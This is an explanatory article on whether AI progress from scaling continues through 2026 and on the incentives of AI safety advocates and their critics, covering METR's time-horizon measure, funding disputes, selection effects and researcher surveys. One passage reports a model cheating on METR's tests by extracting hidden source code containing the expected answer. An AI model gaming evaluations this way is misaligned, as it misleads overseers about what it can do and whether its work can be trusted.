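# Incentives of AI safety advocates and their critics in debates over continued scaling

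## The dispute over AI progress and the people in it

Since late 2024, researchers, investors and politicians have argued over whether artificial intelligence will keep improving at its recent pace. Much of the argument is technical, but a good part concerns motives. Critics say that people who warn of an AI catastrophe gain money and attention from forecasts of fast progress. Those people answer that their critics gain from forecasts of slow progress, because new laws look premature when the technology seems to have stalled.

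In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were gambling with people's lives in a race to build self-improving machines. Within days, as Ough recounts in *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026), critics replied that alarm serves both companies because it excites investors and invites regulation so expensive that no newcomer could compete. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called the affair a "psy op". Even if the critics are correct about who gains, that does not settle whether Coxon was right about the danger.

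### Scaling and the idea of a wall

Scaling means improving AI models by using more computing power, data and training. For years most of the effort went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Researchers found that prediction error falls in a regular way as models and their training grow, a pattern they called scaling laws. These laws include diminishing returns, since each further cut in error of the same proportion requires a multiple of the previous budget. If a company doubles its spending and gets a modest gain, scaling has therefore not necessarily reached a limit.

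Companies now scale reinforcement learning as well. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Companies also let models reason for longer, writing out many intermediate steps before they answer, which uses computing power at every use instead of once in training.

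People who say AI has hit a wall, or plateau, mean that more scaling now brings little further improvement. They often don't specify which kind of scaling or improvement they mean, so two people can disagree about whether there is a wall while both are partly right. For example, pre-training may bring disappointing gains while reinforcement learning brings large ones, and models may improve quickly at coding but remain poor at running a shop.

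The pace of AI progress matters to governments because laws and agencies take years to build. Regulation looks urgent if AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all mental work, may be a few years off. If it is decades off, legislators can wait, learn how the technology behaves and spare a young industry from rules for systems that don't exist yet. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, an August 2025 issue of a newsletter on AI policy, said that once people believe in a slowdown, preparing for powerful AI seems less pressing to them.

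How fast people expect AI to progress doesn't determine which policies they support. Someone who expects slow progress can still want strict laws against what AI does already, and someone who expects AGI by 2028 can oppose regulation for fear that China will get there first. Forecasters' predictions of when AI will reach some milestone are called timelines, and even the long ones have become fairly short. Rob Wiblin argues in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that AGI in 2036 would leave very little time to absorb so large a shock. Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on reducing AI risk, so he belongs to one of the camps.

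### The parties

Safety advocates are people and non-profit organisations whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) fits this description a little loosely, since its main work is measurement. It says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. METR needs the goodwill of these companies because they give it access to the models it evaluates.

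The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario told month by month. In it, a fictional company automates programming in early 2027, uses the resulting AI to do AI research, and by about the end of that year has systems far beyond human ability. In one of the two endings the AI kills humanity, and in the other the developers slow down and keep control.

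Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI models safely even if the models are working against their developers. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of the money it directs comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

Policy opponents are the officials, investors and campaign groups who oppose new regulation of advanced AI. The best-known official among them is David Sacks, a venture investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI. Present-harm critics, such as the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. They often share the policy opponents' doubts about how capable AI is, but tend to want more regulation of the industry.

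AI companies are a separate party to the dispute. They sell the models and raise money on the expectation that the models will improve, so they have a more direct stake in fast progress than any charity has. Some of their leaders and staff also warn of catastrophe, and much of the suspicion about safety advocates stems from this overlap.

### The time horizon

Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model gets right. These scores are hard to compare over several years because models reach the maximum score, or close to it, on one test after another. METR's researchers proposed a different measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

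To get the figure, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, so that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs, β sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is one half.

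METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work unattended, and it does not imply a 50% success rate on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people who set the human times were also new to each task. Wiblin suggests that an employee who knew the software might finish much sooner, in some cases perhaps in a tenth of the time. The tasks also have instructions that leave little out and results that a program can score, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work.

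The AI Futures Project has called the measure the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, and the chart is many people's introduction to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. Its recent readings need careful interpretation. METR (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took a human eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for just five of those. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling error that had inflated some recent results, lowering those results by up to 20%. By May METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

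The worst case came in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded the cheating attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

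These errors can be converted into calendar time. By Wiblin's account, the horizon doubled about every seven months up to mid-2024 and about every four months after that. At the faster rate, a 20% correction equals less than six weeks of progress, and the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half. The trend through 2025 is therefore fairly secure, but the chart gives little indication of exactly how capable the best models of late 2026 are.

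### From the plateau reports to December 2026

In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that new models at OpenAI and other leading companies had gained less from extra pre-training than their makers had hoped. The reports may well have been accurate about pre-training, but many readers wrongly concluded that AI progress in general had stalled. OpenAI had released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, two months earlier, and progress had begun to speed up. Wiblin reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from some 40 benchmarks, rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024 and two to three times faster once reasoning models arrived. Other ways of analyzing the data show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted rival curves to four measures of capability and checked which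 curve best predicted held-back results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

GPT-5 disappointed the public in August 2025, partly because of a troubled launch, which Transformer blames on a broken system for choosing between models, tight usage limits and an unpopular change of personality. The name also raised expectations, because earlier whole numbers in the GPT series had marked much larger models. GPT-5 was not much larger than its predecessors, so there was little reason to expect a leap, and its time horizon fell on the existing trend. Many people nonetheless concluded that AI was nearing its limits, and Sacks soon described predictions of mass job loss as overhyped. The sceptics had some evidence, since METR reported in the same month that AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work on their own) often wrote code that functioned but needed further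 repair before anyone could use it.

Pessimism about AI progress lasted into the autumn. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and said he expected them to need another decade of work. In November Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and a major update to Claude Code, its tool that lets a model write code unattended. By December Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

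Wiblin's best explanation for the jump is that scaling and reinforcement learning had worked again, making a slip less likely at each step of a long job. The arithmetic makes this plausible. A model with a 1% chance of failing at each step of a 100-step job finishes it 37% of the time, and halving that chance raises the figure to 61%. So a steady improvement can feel sudden to someone deciding whether to hand over a job. The post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* instead gives much of the credit to harnesses, the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its work, and criticizes METR's tests for leaving out Claude Code. Even without it, Opus 4.5 reached a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, roughly double that of GPT-5, though with a very wide margin of error. Both the model and its harness had probably improved.

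Anthropic's Mythos appeared in spring 2026 and was rumoured to be about five times the size of the company's previous top models. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, it brought about six months of progress in three, after which the pace seemed to drop back. Wiblin attributes the jump to a bigger pre-training run. If he is right, the kind of scaling that reporters had described as fading in 2024 was producing gains again. In January he had also worried that progress would stall because longer reasoning would make AI more expensive than human labour. He withdrew most of that argument after Redwood Research analysed METR's data and found that the cost of a successful AI run had stayed at around 3% of the cost of a human, even as the tasks grew.

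The pace appears to have picked up again by the autumn. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate depends heavily on method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses of the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

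Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November, higher than the earlier trend predicted. Results on ordinary office work are less impressive. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the leading models averaged 65%. When Hong tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. As of December 2026, then, progress from scaling has not stalled overall, and the open technical question is how far success on checkable tasks carries over to messy ones.

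### How an interest can bend a claim

Critics who say that a forecaster has an interest in a forecast may mean any of three things, and each would produce different evidence.

Deliberate exaggeration is the simplest case, in which the speaker believes one thing and says another. The signs are gaps between public and private statements, or between what people predict and what they do with their own money and careers.

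Motivated reasoning leads people to sincerely believe what is useful or comfortable for them. Their private letters would not expose this bias, because they believe what they say in public. It shows instead when they accept welcome evidence quickly, look for flaws in unwelcome evidence, and err in the same direction over many forecasts.

Selection effects can skew a group's opinions even when every member reasons well and changes their mind when the facts change. A person who thinks AGI is 50 years away will rarely apply to an organisation preparing for it to arrive in five, and a person who fears extinction will rarely join a campaign against AI regulation. To detect a selection effect, one has to ask what people believed before they joined, who left, and what equally expert outsiders think. A correlation between funding and opinion can't distinguish the three cases, since all of them produce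 it.

A listener can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount an interested speaker. Suppose the listener starts at 50% on whether AI progress is continuing. One speaker gains from saying that it is, and would say so with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.80 if it were false. Another speaker loses by saying so, and would do it with probability 0.30 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. The listener multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the speaker's two probabilities, which gives about 54% after hearing the claim from only the first speaker and 86% after hearing it from only the second. The numbers are invented, but a claim is generally stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest.

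| Speaker | Ratio | Belief after "progress continues" | Belief if the speaker does not say it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from the claim | 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2 | 54% | 20% |
| Loses by the claim | 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 | 86% | 42% |

The interested speaker's claim raises the listener's belief by only four points, because the listener would probably have heard it whether or not it was true. A speaker's interest makes a statement weaker evidence but does not make it false, so it is a mistake to conclude that progress has stalled because an interested party says it hasn't. When people who gain from fast progress decline to affirm it, belief should fall a long way (last column), so their concessions deserve more attention than their usual message.

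Ten speakers with a stake in the question would raise the listener's belief to about 85% if they judged independently. But if they share a funder or a social circle, or rely on the same chart, they are closer to one speaker repeated ten times, and the listener's belief stays near 54%.

All of this applies to claims made without evidence. When a speaker publishes evidence that others can check, readers can judge the evidence itself, and the speaker's interest matters much less. METR publishes the analysis code and raw data behind its time horizons, so even a hostile reader can rerun the analysis. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers therefore cannot rerun that study and have to decide how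 far they trust METR.

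## The case that safety advocates gain from predicting fast progress

Critics make three accusations against safety advocates and often conflate them. Some say that organisations raise alarm because donors pay for it. Others say that calling a product dangerous also advertises its power. A less prominent complaint, shared by some people in the field, is that jobs preparing for AGI attract people who already expect it soon and put off everyone else.

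Most published versions of these accusations focus on claims about how dangerous AI is rather than when it will arrive. A donor could give as much to prevent a catastrophe predicted for 2060 as one predicted for 2029, so to show that advocates gain from predicting fast progress in particular, a critic has to show that the support they receive depends on the predicted date.

### Donors and deadlines

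In November 2025 David Sacks wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. According to Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025), Sacks said "propaganda money" had paid for a worldwide campaign of warnings about "Godlike" AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% of Americans.

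Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. They include Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement against AI risk is "top down" and has no real grassroots support. She made much the same argument in Techdirt in December 2023, when she estimated the funding at half a billion dollars.

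The accusation grew more elaborate in September 2026. Ough recounts a claim by the researcher Parker Thayer that accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had spread Jacob Coxon's resignation post in its crucial first minutes. Thayer said they were part of the same overlapping funding networks as the AI companies, and called the affair the start of a sophisticated "PR operation" for regulation. The blogger Kevin Bass then published a long article on X, with his evidence on GitHub. *Anthropic大瓜被扒出*, by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026), summarises his charge that one circle of people both raises the alarm and receives the budgets, the powers and the right to judge that go with solving the problem.

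*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, describes a loop in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations find alarming incidents, and philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover the incidents. The resulting fear strengthens the demand for evaluators with more power, and the people who defined the danger are the obvious candidates for the job.

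A few donors do supply much of the money, and evaluators would gain work from a law requiring evaluations. Sacks's claim about public opinion is much weaker. China and the United States differ in many ways besides their exposure to Moskovitz's grants, so the poll can't isolate the effect of the money. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. If a campaign about extinction had created the distrust, more of the distrustful would probably mention extinction.

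The accusers also count the money without connecting it to dates, but expecting AGI sooner can raise annual funding. Suppose a donor has set aside $10 billion for AI risk and wants to spend all of it before AGI arrives. Grants would average $500 million a year if the donor expects AGI in 20 years, and $2 billion a year if the donor expects it in five. The total is the same, but on the shorter timeline the organisations that exist today would receive four times as much each year and wouldn't have to share the money with organisations founded after those five years.

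This gives advocates a reason to prefer short timelines, within limits. A donor who expects AGI in 18 months may doubt that a new institute could hire its staff in time. The best forecast for fundraising is therefore near enough to be urgent but far enough away for the grant to do some good, and the predicted date has to move later as the years pass. Evidence for the accusation would include grants that rise when forecasts shorten and fall when they lengthen, or organisations that lost support after publishing a later date. Grants that held steady through the pessimism about AI progress in autumn 2025 would be evidence against it.

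Donors who own shares in AI companies have a more direct financial interest in fast progress, because those shares gain value when investors expect better models. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic and say they did so to help steer it. Future donors may have a similar stake. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, the head of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

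Predicting fast progress can also bring financial gain through regulation. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the complaint that safety donors promote rules that will favour Anthropic. A company that wants such rules soon needs the danger to seem close. Anthropic answers that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. The complaint would be stronger if Anthropic supported only rules that cost its smaller rivals more than they cost Anthropic.

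Words like "propaganda" and "PR operation" imply deliberate exaggeration, and some critics accuse forecasters of it outright. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), a review of a documentary about AI, quotes the newsletter writer David William Silva, who says that the people predicting extinction know they lack the evidence and carry on because "the believers, on the other hand, are a market". Silva infers this from the forecasters' conduct and cites no private statement that contradicts their public ones.

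Weiss-Blatt's own reporting also contains a counterexample in Stop AI, a small volunteer group in the San Francisco Bay Area. By her account in December 2025, it has none of the big donors' money. When asked about its finances online, the group replied that its members were poor. Yet they have predicted extinction as forcefully as any funded institute, and some have faced trial for blocking OpenAI's doors. One founder said in October 2024 that a criminal record would hardly matter if everyone was going to be dead within a few years.

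The example of one unpaid group shows that people can sincerely hold the most extreme forecasts against their own interests, so deliberate lying is a poor general explanation for such forecasts. We can't infer from this one group what the paid groups would believe without their salaries.

The money could still make the warnings seem more widely shared than they are. Weiss-Blatt notes that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about extinction. Organisations that coordinate their message for a grant do not provide independent support for it, even if all of them are honest.

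### Danger as an advertisement

Critics who focus on present harms usually start with the product rather than the donors. Lee Vinsel, a scholar at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that both feeds on hype and feeds it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies the term to Coxon's resignation. He doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon or of Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, but that researchers describe its behaviour as if it had goals, then treat these as real causes that could lead it to seek power. In his view, this makes their own work seem supremely important and in need of vast investment.

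Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). According to the broadcaster KQED, they argue that "boosters" who promise paradise and "doomers" who predict extinction have much in common. Both groups assume that AI is all-powerful and inevitable, according to the podcast Voices of VR's account of the book. A review in Eye magazine says Bender and Hanna also criticize doomers for inflating the industry's importance and ignoring the threats it poses now.

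Bender and her co-author's argument depends on their doubt that scaling will produce superhuman AI. When Hendrix (2025) interviewed them in *Taking on the AI Con*, Bender mocked the idea that more parameters, text and training time would make a language model smarter than people. If she is right, warnings about superhuman AI advertise something the companies cannot build. Otherwise, the warnings may still help sales, but they also describe the product accurately.

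In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, takes no side on that question and argues that a warning can be true and still be an advertisement. In his account, the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end the species. He writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He thinks the warnings help sell AI, "intentional or not".

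Serazio's and Seymour's argument concerns the effect of a warning rather than the motive behind it, so it doesn't require the speaker to be insincere. An effect becomes an incentive only if somebody notices it and responds. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* suggests that company leaders probably saw how well the story of existential risk was working and pushed ahead, though they might have agreed on it in a secret meeting in 2023. Such a process could produce motivated reasoning, as executives come to find a profitable fear convincing, or it could simply reward those who were frightened all along.

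The companies would collect most of this profit. A charity that warns about AI sells no models, so unless its donors own shares in the companies, it at most gives them free advertising. Some safety advocates dislike this position, because to persuade a sceptic that AI could be dangerous they first have to persuade the sceptic that it is capable, which helps the companies sell it.

Dates matter more to investors than to charitable donors, because investors discount distant profits. At a discount rate of 15% a year, a profit expected in five years is worth about eight times as much today as the same profit expected in 20. AI companies therefore have a strong interest in forecasts of fast progress. But investors pay for expected capability and revenue, and a company could promise both without mentioning extinction. Warning of extinction also gives investors reason to fear that governments may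 restrict the product, that customers may sue, or that the technology could kill everyone, including them. The advertising argument works only if the warning raises more money than a forecast of the same capability would without it.

The evidence that safety advocates gain from predicting fast progress is thin. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation 17 days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the dangers of AI. The article argues that the timing was no coincidence. But investors rarely settle a deal of that size in 17 days, so they had probably been negotiating before the essay came out. Anthropic's models were also selling well. The timing would be stronger evidence if rival companies with similar growth and quieter leaders had found it harder to raise money.

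Company leaders have not all chosen the same message about AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was closer to hysteria than to a valid concern, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving soon. If warnings of extinction were reliably good for business, both men went years without using an easy way to promote their companies.

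Serazio's research gives another reason for doubt. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes that include efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. The commercials he describes offer help with a book club, a child's fan letter or a eulogy. AI companies therefore seem to advertise their products to customers as useful and homey. Investors and recruits are the likelier audience for frightening claims, and the effect of those claims on them is harder to observe.

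It is also unclear what evidence would refute the argument. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that almost any way a company describes AI now sounds suspicious. If it says today's models will transform their lives, people doubt it from their own experience, and if it says future models will be far more powerful, they ask why it is racing to build them. A critic who treats both warnings and reassurance as marketing, and silence as concealment, is no longer testing the argument. A fair test would show some investors or business customers a forecast of capability alone, show others the same forecast with a warning of catastrophe, and compare what each group was willing to pay. A lower price from the second group would suggest that the warning works poorly as advertising.

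Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts from other problems with AI. AlgorithmWatch suspects that politicians and journalists found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies has made the real problems worse. But Marcus also defends Coxon against falsehoods about his career and the unsupported claim that Coxon was a Democratic operative, and he values Coxon's resignation post as evidence of what people in the companies think.

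A company that wants to distract regulators from its current products probably has a reason to prefer long timelines. Regulators can discuss a dramatic but remote danger at summits without passing a law this year. If they think the danger is three years away, they may restrict the models that the company's revenue depends on. Some critics say that warnings both raise investment and hold off regulation, but short timelines serve the first interest and long timelines serve the second.

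### Who takes the job

A funder that wants alarming forecasts doesn't have to edit anyone's work or ask them to exaggerate, because it can choose applicants who are already alarmed. *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, from the newsletter Amuse on X, makes this argument about the Tarbell Center, which runs journalism fellowships with money from Coefficient Giving. The newsletter is openly partisan, but the argument is a good one. The newsletter's writer had applied for support as someone who sees AI as an industrial revolution rather than an apocalypse, and expected a refusal. A refusal would prove little by itself, since funders turn down applicants for many reasons. A record of how applicants with different views fared would be much better evidence.

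Faine Greenwood, who writes about drones, makes the same complaint through satire in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026). Greenwood imagines a government that neglects aviation engineers and pays new graduates to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The researchers all took the job because they believe the probability is high.

The effect can be strong even if nobody lies or changes their mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, 200 expect AGI within ten years and 800 expect it later. If 8% of the first group and 1% of the second join safety organisations, those organisations will have 16 staff who expect AGI within ten years and eight who don't. Two-thirds of the staff will then hold the view, compared with a fifth of all the researchers. If half of the eight later leave because the work seems premature, the share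 among staff will rise to 80%.

Sceptics within effective altruism also offer a social explanation for short timelines. People whose colleagues have short timelines hear forecasts shrink from ten years to five to three, and may treat each new forecast as fresh evidence when it is partly based on their own. Doubters in such a group suffer socially for speaking up, and when they stay quiet or leave, the agreement looks more complete than it is.

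The accusation that safety advocates gain from predicting fast progress is the only one that depends on the predicted date, because a person's timeline determines whether safety work seems worth doing. It is also the oldest, and researchers looked for bias in AI predictions well before the present dispute. Some suspected that forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), using 95 dated predictions of human-level AI that went back to 1950. They compared the dates with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no tendency for predictions to fall just within the forecasters' lifetimes.

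The 2012 study did find that more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead. The experts' predictions also looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Predicting that AI is always a couple of decades away would help with fundraising. However, Weiss-Blatt dates the start of effective altruism's funding of AI risk to 2014. People were already making such predictions before that money existed, so it cannot fully explain them.

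AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of AI, reanalysed the same collection of predictions in 2015 and found that people working specifically on AGI expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did. The gap was about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and at least 60 years among the least optimistic. Selection would produce such a gap, although people who work on AGI might also know something the others don't. AI Impacts also examined publication bias, the possibility that people announce early dates more readily than late ones, and judged that it probably shifted the median prediction by less than a decade.

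These results warn that a similar gap may exist in the present debate, but they don't measure it. The AGI researchers of that period were mostly trying to build the technology, and few of them were safety advocates. Readers also can't correct a current forecast by adding the old gap to it. Forecasters now have trends in measured capability, which most of those in the 2012 collection lacked, and better evidence should narrow the differences between groups. A new survey could check whether it has by asking safety staff and other researchers with equal knowledge of current models for their timelines.

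The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued in 2023 that selection acts on arguments as well as people. A small and able community had spent years developing reasons to expect dangerous AGI, he said, and no comparable community had worked as hard on reasons against. Even a fair-minded reader of all the published arguments would therefore find the case for danger better developed. Opponents of regulation have more money and organisation now than in 2023, and Sacks has started a political campaign fund of his own. But such funds pay mainly for political persuasion, which is a poor substitute for the research Sempere thought was missing.

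Evidence that safety advocates change their minds would count against deliberate exaggeration, and to some extent against motivated reasoning, but it would not weaken the selection argument. A group that recruits people with short timelines can update sensibly, lengthening its forecasts after disappointing results and shortening them after surprisingly fast progress, and still start each time from a date that is too early. The selection argument would be weaker if the group's forecasts came true on time.

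## The case that safety advocates have no such interest, or the opposite one

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander answers people who think AI companies warn of extinction to sell products, distract from present harms or win friendly regulation. He calls all these explanations "clearly false". His main evidence is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that some employees gave up large sums to speak out. Alexander has a side in the dispute, since he helped write *AI 2027*.

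Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether people sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. But safety advocates are also accused of gaining by saying AI will keep improving quickly, and a person can sincerely believe AI is dangerous and still be biased about its pace of improvement. The arguments about pace come mostly from discussions among safety advocates.

### Concern that came before the money

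Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Dario Amodei, the early AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and several others debated how to deal with superintelligence that might destroy humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. By 2017 he was working at OpenAI, and he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he mainly worked on safety and hoped competing AI organisations could learn to cooperate.

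That year Amodei also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI companies might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley later told The New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money. If Hedley remembers this correctly, at least one executive who cared a lot about fundraising did not see warnings of catastrophe as a way to do it.

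The 2013 discussion is good evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to sell Anthropic's models. It is weaker evidence about why he still believes in it. He had little to lose by changing his mind in 2013, but he now runs a company whose reputation depends partly on taking the danger seriously, so motivated reasoning could help preserve a belief he formed honestly.

The sincerity of early advocates is also consistent with a selection effect, since people who worried about superintelligence in 2013 but thought it was a century away had little reason to found an AI company or a safety organisation. And fearing superintelligence in 2013 did not mean predicting that scaling would still be working in 2026.

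### What researchers outside the companies think

Alexander relies most on a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, who had published at leading conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. AI Impacts ran the survey and has run similar ones since 2016.

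Surveys of this kind have low response rates. For the 2023 edition, AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. If half of the respondents hold some view, the share of everyone invited who holds it could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. How well the results represent those invited therefore depends on whether worried researchers were more likely to respond.

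AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives several reasons to think that this bias was small in 2023. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, AI Impacts paid participants, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole group. People rarely spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote a cause they have barely considered, so keen safety advocates probably did not create the result.

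AI Impacts is less convincing when it answers the charge that it wants to please its funders. It says money for this work has been easy to find, which leaves little incentive to please anyone. But the money may have been easy to find because funders liked the results.

A separate survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Safety advocates can argue that understanding the arguments makes people worry, while critics can argue that people read the arguments because they already worry. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

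*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while malicious use, misuse and misinformation were all more common. This looks very different from Alexander's conclusion, but the two surveys are compatible because one asked for a probability and the other for the biggest worry. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance but expects the danger to arise in 2070 might well worry more about misinformation now. If many respondents think this way, they agree with safety advocates about the danger but disagree about how soon it will arrive.

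AI Impacts has criticised this survey for a response rate of 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The difference is mostly in who is counted. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 4,260 (4%) remained in the final data. AI Impacts' own 15% response rate includes anyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is the closer comparison, though neither survey got responses from most of the field.

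They found that researchers who worked in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This supports Alexander's argument, since few of these researchers seem to have adopted alarm as a commercial strategy.

The surveys give safety advocates much less support on timelines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 results, gives unaided machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. That bar is higher than AGI, which requires only nearly all mental work, but the 50% date is still two decades later than the superhuman systems in *AI 2027*. The 50% date for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. Machines that were better at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.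 Researchers' dates are therefore an unreliable standard for judging anyone else's.

These forecasts have also moved earlier. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 results in its title as "sooner than we thought". Both surveys are old for this field, and the 2023 one predates the first prominent reasoning models.

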